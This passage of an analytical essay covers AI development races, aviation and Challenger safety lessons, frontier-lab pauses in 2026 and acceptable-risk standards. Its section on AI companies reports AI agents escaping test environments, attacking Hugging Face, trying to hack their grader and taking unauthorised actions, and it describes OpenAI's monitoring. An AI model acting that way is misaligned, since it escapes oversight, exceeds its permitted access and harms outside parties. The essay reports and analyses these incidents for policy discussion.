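or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The result changes if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own ability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every ability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

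Applying these formulas to a few cases gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Ability range μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know own ability | Teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

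Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a larger μ, which means that ability counts for more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, five teams are safer than two, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

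Surprisingly, teams can have more reason to gamble when they know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind, while teams that don't know their position have neither reason. This is an argument against publicising how far ahead each team is, but it doesn't tell us much about requiring teams to publish their safety measures, because the model doesn't include that kind of disclosure.

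Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but could do more to reduce enmity, for example by merging teams or sharing discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to another option, in which companies promise to share extreme profits. If losers get part of the winner's gains, companies have less reason to risk a disaster to avoid losing.

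### How far to trust the model

The most doubtful assumption is that every bit of safety slows a team down. Suppose that in the two-team example the first 0.6 of safety doesn't, because a product without it would fail in development or find no buyers. Neither team then gains by going below 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. If the same is true of the first 0.95, the chance falls to 5%. So the danger depends heavily on how much safety a developer would want for its own reasons, which varies between technologies. Later race models often make the same assumption, so they don't resolve this doubt. For instance, in *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams pay an extra cost and also move more slowly.

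The model also includes no harm from delay, so nobody loses anything if all the teams slow down, and all the risk they take is needless. That is clearly wrong for a medicine that dying patients are waiting for. Few markets give the winner everything, either. Airbus and Boeing have both sold thousands of single-aisle jets, regardless of which released a new version first.

High enmity also makes little sense when the possible disaster is extreme. A team that expects a failure to kill everyone, itself included, should much prefer a rival's success, so its enmity, e, should be close to 0. In practice, the danger may come more from teams that don't expect the disaster than from teams that hate each other.

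Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

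After a prediction failed, the researchers searched the data further and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks than players who were ahead, though that effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The findings fit the race model fairly well, but because they came from this later search, somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The experiment also had no group that played without an opponent, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

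### Why competition has not ruined aviation safety

Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard on thin margins, yet flying is extremely safe. US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. In a 2020 study, Will Hunt, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether competition to adopt AI would change this. He interviewed people in the industry and found little sign that it would. Companies were trying AI in predictive maintenance and route planning, where mistakes are less dangerous, and keeping it out of flight control. Gupta's (2020) summary of the study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, describes the result as a gentle race to the top.

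Hunt credits regulation first. No maker can sell an airliner that regulators have not certified, so none can get ahead by skipping certification. He also argues that missing rules can slow companies down. In an article for Fortune (2020), he describes Andy Taylor of NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, who wanted AI to tell controllers when a runway was clear. Taylor's biggest obstacle was that aviation had no safety rules for AI, so there was no requirement he could show he had met. Aircraft makers were reluctant to invest for a similar reason, since a future rule might exclude whatever they built. In the race model, a clear rule can reduce the time that safety takes.

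The consequences of a crash also restrain aircraft makers, who can face fines, cancelled orders and years of distrust. The industry customarily avoids competing on safety, because doubt about one aircraft makes passengers nervous about all of them. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Companies are also unusually open with each other about their mistakes.

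Regulation works only if the regulator can check what the company tells it, and existing rules may not suit a new technology. Hunt points out that certifiers try to analyse every possible input and output of a system, which is often impossible for an AI model.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, in principle makes a company treat other people's losses as its own. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for an accident that does $100 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to care about the $90 billion it can't cover. Injured people also have to prove what the company did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing at many AI labs makes it hard to establish liability.

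Reputation also depends on whether carelessness is exposed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance of exposure to a race model. Teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless team sells nothing if outsiders find out. A careless team that works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival gets 60% of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of exposure cancels that gain, if we ignore the money the team saves on precautions and any prize for finishing first. In aviation, exposure after an accident is close to certain. Investigators spent two years and about $40 million searching the Atlantic seabed for an Air France jet that crashed in 2009. Harm that is slow or scattered, or that several products could have caused, is much easier to hide.

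The custom of not competing on safety discourages misleading advertisements, but it also prevents a maker with a safer aircraft from winning customers by saying so. That leaves more of the work of making aircraft safe to regulators.

Hunt's study is good evidence of how aviation companies approached AI around 2020. It is weaker evidence that competition can't overwhelm safety in aviation, partly because people in the industry have a strong incentive to tell an interviewer that safety comes first. Hunt also rightly used the 737 MAX crashes to show how severely the market punishes failure, but the prospect of that punishment did not prevent the crashes.

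### Launch pressure and Challenger

Deadlines can displace safety work even when an organization has no competitor. NASA, the US space agency, had promised that its space shuttle would make space operations "routine and economical", which required frequent flights. In 1985 it flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in *Pressures on the System* that even nine flights had strained NASA's staff and equipment. Technicians were taking parts from one shuttle so that another could fly.

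On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. On a conference call with NASA the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers at the company and at NASA's Marshall centre decided to launch anyway. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, noted in *The Silent Safety Program* that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

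The schedule also left NASA less time to learn from each flight. NASA held its formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found O-ring erosion in that shuttle's boosters. The finding reached a lower-level review the day before launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

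The safe return of earlier flights reassured managers but was weak evidence of safety. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th mission. If the true risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, NASA had a 79% chance of getting through the first 24 without a loss. Feynman especially criticised how officials treated the damaged O-rings. Hot gas had eroded one ring by a third of its radius, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three" because a ring failed in tests only when the cut was three times as deep. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

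NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of at least two losses is about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is less than one in a million. The engineers' figure was therefore far closer, but not all engineers gave sensible estimates. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300 and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100.

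The disagreement also shows a limitation of the race model, in which each team knows how safe its project is and decides how much safety to give up. A manager who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 sees almost no benefit in a delay and may launch without thinking he has given up any safety.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains why she came to see the Challenger accident as a mistake rather than misconduct. She had at first largely shared the common view that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind after she studied three apparent rule violations closely and found that all of them followed NASA's own rules. Over several years, staff had come to accept O-ring damage as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Schedule and budget pressure still matter in her account, mainly because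 they shaped what people at NASA regarded as ordinary.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall centre, goes further in defending the managers, arguing that investigators "tended to read history backwards" and ignored the many successful tests that had persuaded managers the joint was safe. The warning about hindsight is fair, but the chapter also contains evidence that weakens this defence. In January 1978, eight years before the accident, two Marshall engineers wrote that the joint needed urgent attention to prevent leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". A former project manager also recalled that tests had been too few and too mild, partly to save money.

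The Commission that investigated the Challenger accident questioned everyone who played a key role in the launch decision and found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed NASA to launch. So the accident is good evidence that a tight schedule can use up the time and staff that safety depends on, but much weaker evidence that anyone put the schedule ahead of a known danger that night.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

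Boeing's rival Airbus was selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its single-aisle jet, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft from the 1960s. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Boeing managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms to keep the programme on schedule.

The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same sequence caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157. Before the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator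 and had called the result "catastrophic".

Regulation, the restraint that Hunt puts first, had not stopped any of this. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. They know the aircraft best, and the agency would otherwise need far more engineers, but they also depend on the company for their pay and promotion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA did not itself analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, nearly two years after it had certified the aircraft. The FAA's draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff regarded this as proof that the system was broken, since an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice in five months.

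Delegation can't be the whole explanation. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that it is nearly universal among manufacturers. Most aircraft that makers help to certify do not crash like this. It seems more likely that delegation made it easier for a particular error to get through at a company with strong reasons not to look for errors.

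The grounding after the second crash cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). That was probably far more than a second sensor and better pilot training would have cost, so even a company that cared only about profit should have paid for them. Boeing's managers, like NASA's, do not seem to have believed that a disaster was likely, and a penalty does little to restrain people who don't expect to pay it.

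Rivalry with Airbus is part of the explanation, but its role is easy to overstate. Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote their report after the accidents, with about 600,000 pages of records to search, and found that a Boeing engineer had questioned the reliance on a single sensor. That warning looks damning now, but other aircraft programmes probably have similar warnings on file about faults that never hurt anyone, and countdown clocks that nobody has investigated. Measuring how much danger deadlines add would require comparing programmes under heavy and light pressure, including the many that ended well.

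The FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash is harder to judge. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the flights continue while Boeing worked on the software. Over an assumed 30 years of flying, 15 crashes would average one every two years, or a bit less than a one-in-five chance of a crash in any five months. The chance was lower at the time because Boeing had delivered only part of the fleet. So the FAA probably expected no crash before the fix was ready. If the new software had arrived before March, few people would have heard of the estimate, but the decision would have been just as risky. Passengers boarding a MAX that winter did not know about the estimate, and the FAA had accepted the risk for them.

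## How AI companies choose between safety and speed

The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash. Frontier AI companies make most of the equivalent decisions themselves, many of them long before a customer sees the model.

### Where a company can slow down

Before a large training run, a company can wait until its security and its tests are ready for the model it expects to produce. This is a safe time to wait because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet, but the staff have to guess what the model will be able to do. Once training starts, the company decides how closely to watch the model and how long to test it. It then decides when and to whom to release the model, and when its own researchers may use it to help build the next one. Outsiders rarely hear about the decision on internal use, although it may matter most for the pace of AI. A company that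 holds back a release but uses the model in its own research delays its customers' access without slowing its own progress much.

OpenAI described some of these choices in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That summer, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. Separately, it found early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. For the latest models it meant to release, it paused one stage of training for two weeks and left its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over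 safety, and its own policy had committed it to a pause once a model's hacking abilities reached the critical level.

OpenAI's safety measures took computing power as well as time. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. A company could therefore keep to its schedule and still devote a lot of computing power to safety, or save that computing power and take more risk without releasing anything sooner.

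### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies publish policies on when they will stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

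Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The company still commits to delay when it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but the commitment lapses if the lead disappears. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* compares the company to a pilot with an unresolved fault on the checklist and a rival already in the air, when nobody outside the cockpit can stop the flight.

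The case for such clauses is that a careful company may do harm by stopping alone. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company builds it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. Dropping out would then make things worse for everybody. The company would also probably break a promise to stop in those circumstances, so the promise would be worth little.

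But every company can reason this way. Lawfare points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If two companies each believe the 80% and 60% figures, at least one is wrong. Both carry on, and they lose whatever better odds they could have had by slowing down together.

OpenAI's clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a product adds to a baseline such as the products already available. This works fairly well for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from one unprotected model, a second model of the same ability gives him little extra help. It works badly for loss of control, because each system can fail separately. If five companies each run a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%, and the other four systems do not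 reduce any company's own 2% risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer's.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, thinks AI companies helped to create the race they now cite as an excuse. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. That is uncertain, because some developers might have ignored or escaped such laws. An exception to a safety promise seems defensible if it is limited to misuse and someone outside the company confirms what the rival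 has done. But an exception that covers every kind of risk, and lets the company judge its own lead, frees it from the promise just when keeping it would hurt its business.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Seven months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting progress. He developed the argument further in the November sequel.

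He starts from the claim that AI's abilities are advancing faster than safety work. He writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some outside evidence supports the claim of a speedup. Ortutay reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No comparable figure exists for the speed of safety work, so the claim that it is falling behind rests largely on incidents.

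The Hugging Face attack worries Amodei most. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for that forecast. Other incidents make the underlying problem look common. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These tests suggest what may happen when safeguards fail, but they can exaggerate the danger to ordinary users. In the incidents that Anthropic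 investigated itself, it had deliberately switched off the models' normal safeguards against hacking.

Amodei next argues that extra time is now useful. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to prevent such behaviour to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers can learn from them. In the earlier model of delay, his argument implies that k, the speed of safety progress, was close to zero in 2023 and is now much higher. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

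It is plausible that better models are more useful to study, but this doesn't determine when to slow down. If so, next year's models will be more useful still, which is a reason to continue. Amodei's argument also depends on the claim that next year's models may be too dangerous to study safely, which he supports mainly with the botnet forecast.

His remaining premise is that companies can tolerate a modest delay. In the second essay, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of that lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If METR's estimate is right, progress has sped up enough that Anthropic gives up about as much in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay a year earlier.

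These premises are hard to reconcile, because he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk but that the United States can give up at most a year of its lead. To close the gap, he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. His argument therefore supports a short delay by one company only as a first step, and most of the benefit he describes depends on others agreeing.

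He rejects stopping AI development entirely as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

### What Anthropic did and what it asks of law

Anthropic acted more slowly than one might expect from its warnings. When OpenAI announced its pause in mid-August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 1, after finding that Claude had taken unauthorised actions, Anthropic had paused some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product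 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

The measures announced on November 30 went further, and Amodei says no incident prompted them. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier.

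After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. It is small, but it restricts the use of new models that is least visible to outsiders, and a company can repeat it with every model.

Amodei wants Congress to impose similar duties on every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to improve its successors. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas,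 and companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

The proposed legal wait of 90 days is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company racing its competitors can sincerely support such a law and still be unwilling to wait 90 days by itself, though this may look hypocritical.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI had already slowed down twice by the time of Amodei's second essay. After the August pause, it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, when another agent escaped from its training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly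 at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His agreement with Amodei is some evidence for their view, because they work for direct competitors and neither company obviously gains by admitting that its safety methods are inadequate.

The companies have differed over who should set the pace. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported pacing and had promised to match Anthropic's decision to let in outside evaluators. The same article notes that Amodei, Anthropic's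 chief executive, wanted a waiver from US antitrust law. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expects OpenAI to struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

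Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed no visible sign of slowing down. The day before the two essays appeared, it credited a big advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants the law to restrain.

### Is six weeks far too little?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's training delay will barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates, which are medians with wide uncertainty around them:

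| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, for every improvement in models from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

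The first figure is low because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can start the next run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it repeats with every model, slowing the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

Two or three days is a good estimate of how much later the danger will arrive, but it doesn't measure how much better prepared Anthropic will be. The earlier model of delay gives a rough idea of that. In its first example, a six-week wait lowers the risk from 10% to 9.4%. That wait gives up 0.12b and avoids about 0.56b in expected losses, nearly five times as much. The best delay in that example is 3.2 years, so a six-week delay can be well worth making and still be much too short. Moving 100 people to safety work could matter more than the delay itself, since it may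 speed up safety progress for as long as they stay there.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. He doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, and he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

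People who oppose any slowdown often cite the same competition with China. Amodei uses this argument against a full pause, and Lifland partly accepts it in his fallback plan. But it only rules out delays that would use up the American lead, which six weeks clearly would not. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants much more caution than Anthropic has shown, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The argument is much stronger against a delay of several years without an agreement.

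Such an agreement may be hard to get on Amodei's terms. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. A Chinese developer could reasonably object that this would require the country that is behind to accept limits and stay behind. The risks would be no smaller, but China would have a reason to suspect that the United States talks about safety partly to keep its lead.

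Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long slowdown could lead to many preventable deaths. But critics who call the six-week delay useless can't easily call it deadly too, because if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably postpones medical ones by about as little. The public loses more clearly from Anthropic's pause on general releases, which keeps finished models from people who could use them now.

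### Commercial motives

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, raising a record $81 billion. Eleven days later it announced that its next model would be late, and its shares rose 15.9%. Other news may have moved the price, so one day's trading doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that they punished the company for caution.

When Anthropic spoke in June about the option of pausing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, suspected that frontier companies exaggerate the danger of freely downloadable models because those models threaten their profits. The June statement did commit Anthropic to very little, but the November measures are harder to dismiss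 as rhetoric because they took senior researchers off work that improves the company's products. Garicano's suspicion fits some of the proposed rules better than others. Compulsory testing might burden small developers most, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly bind companies like Anthropic.

A company can also have good commercial reasons to be careful. Semafor argues that for OpenAI "safety is the product", because the company won't survive if its models are unreliable. On that view, the August pause was ordinary quality control. This should reassure customers more than bystanders. A company will lose a client if its model leaks the client's files, so it has a strong reason to fix the model, but a small chance of a catastrophe that ruins everybody hardly affects next year's sales.

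### What one company's delay can show

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because companies compete for staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is some evidence that companies do copy each other. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's attempt to set this example from the front of the field also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. Using outside evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, so it would be stronger evidence if a rival that was catching up postponed its own training run.

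Outsiders can learn more about a company from a voluntary delay if a careless company would have refused to make it. Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders can't tell how much work the company postponed without seeing the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought employees would expose such a trick. The transfer of staff is more convincing because it would be harder to fake.

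OpenAI had written down in advance that it would pause development if a model reached a certain level, and in August it did so. This is evidence that a published commitment can affect what a company does under competitive pressure. But the Hugging Face attack had also just embarrassed OpenAI, so it might have paused without any policy. Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger, so it is better evidence of foresight, but it gives less reason to think anyone can predict when the company will slow down again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

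The delay also can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because Anthropic set the higher standard itself and will decide in January whether the standard has been met. Anthropic slowed down while it was at or near the front of the field, where even its weakened policy can require a delay. It has not yet faced the harder case, in which a rival has overtaken it and its safety staff still want more time.

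## What acceptable risk means and how established fields set it

Anthropic needs some idea of what makes a risk acceptable before it trains its next model. Regulators of older technologies have struggled with the same problem for decades. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the available methods in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. They concluded that no single number can express how much risk a society accepts, because people choose between options that differ in more than their risk.

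Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Suppose a heart operation kills 2% of patients, and patients who go without it have a 10% chance of dying. Most patients would have the operation. If surgeons then develop a procedure that works just as well and kills only 1%, the 2% risk is no longer acceptable, even though the old operation is as dangerous as before. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) gives the example of a driver who takes an extra risk to pass a slow car but might also put off a trip home until well after the bars close.

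A court case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastics, obliged the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide what risk was acceptable. In the late 1980s the agency surveyed the standards of government agencies and other institutions, looking for a common level. It found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thinks finding one would have been more worrying, because nobody can defend a single level for every technology without first deciding, on principle, to ignore all the other differences between them.

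Numerical limits can still be useful, because a regulator that certifies thousands of aircraft parts can't reconsider for each one whether the risk of flying is acceptable. But a limit makes sense only as a record of an earlier choice between options, and it can go out of date when the options change.

### Tolerable risk and ALARP

British safety regulators prefer to call a risk "tolerable", meaning that people put up with it in return for some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. Fischhoff describes a tolerable risk as one that people accept until they can find a better trade-off.

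In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The legal duty to take reasonable precautions applies at every level, but inspectors don't usually ask for more precautions when the risk is below 1 in a million.

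Under ALARP, an operator must make a safety improvement unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, a test that British courts have used since 1949. A fixed threshold, by contrast, requires nothing more once the operator meets it, even if another improvement would cost almost nothing.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. That is 0.001 expected deaths a year, or 0.04 over the 40 years the plant will run. A stronger storage tank would halve the chance, preventing 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the tank is worth £40,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the operator to buy it at £30,000 but not at £100,000. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test requires the operator to buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If that means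 more than three times the benefit, the operator must buy the tank at any price up to £120,000.

British law doesn't fix that multiple. In the 1980s the safety regulator suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high ones. At 10, the plant would have to pay up to £400,000 for the same tank. This flexibility lets inspectors consider circumstances, but it also makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough. A threshold is more predictable, but it gives companies no reason to go beyond it.

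### Individual and societal risk

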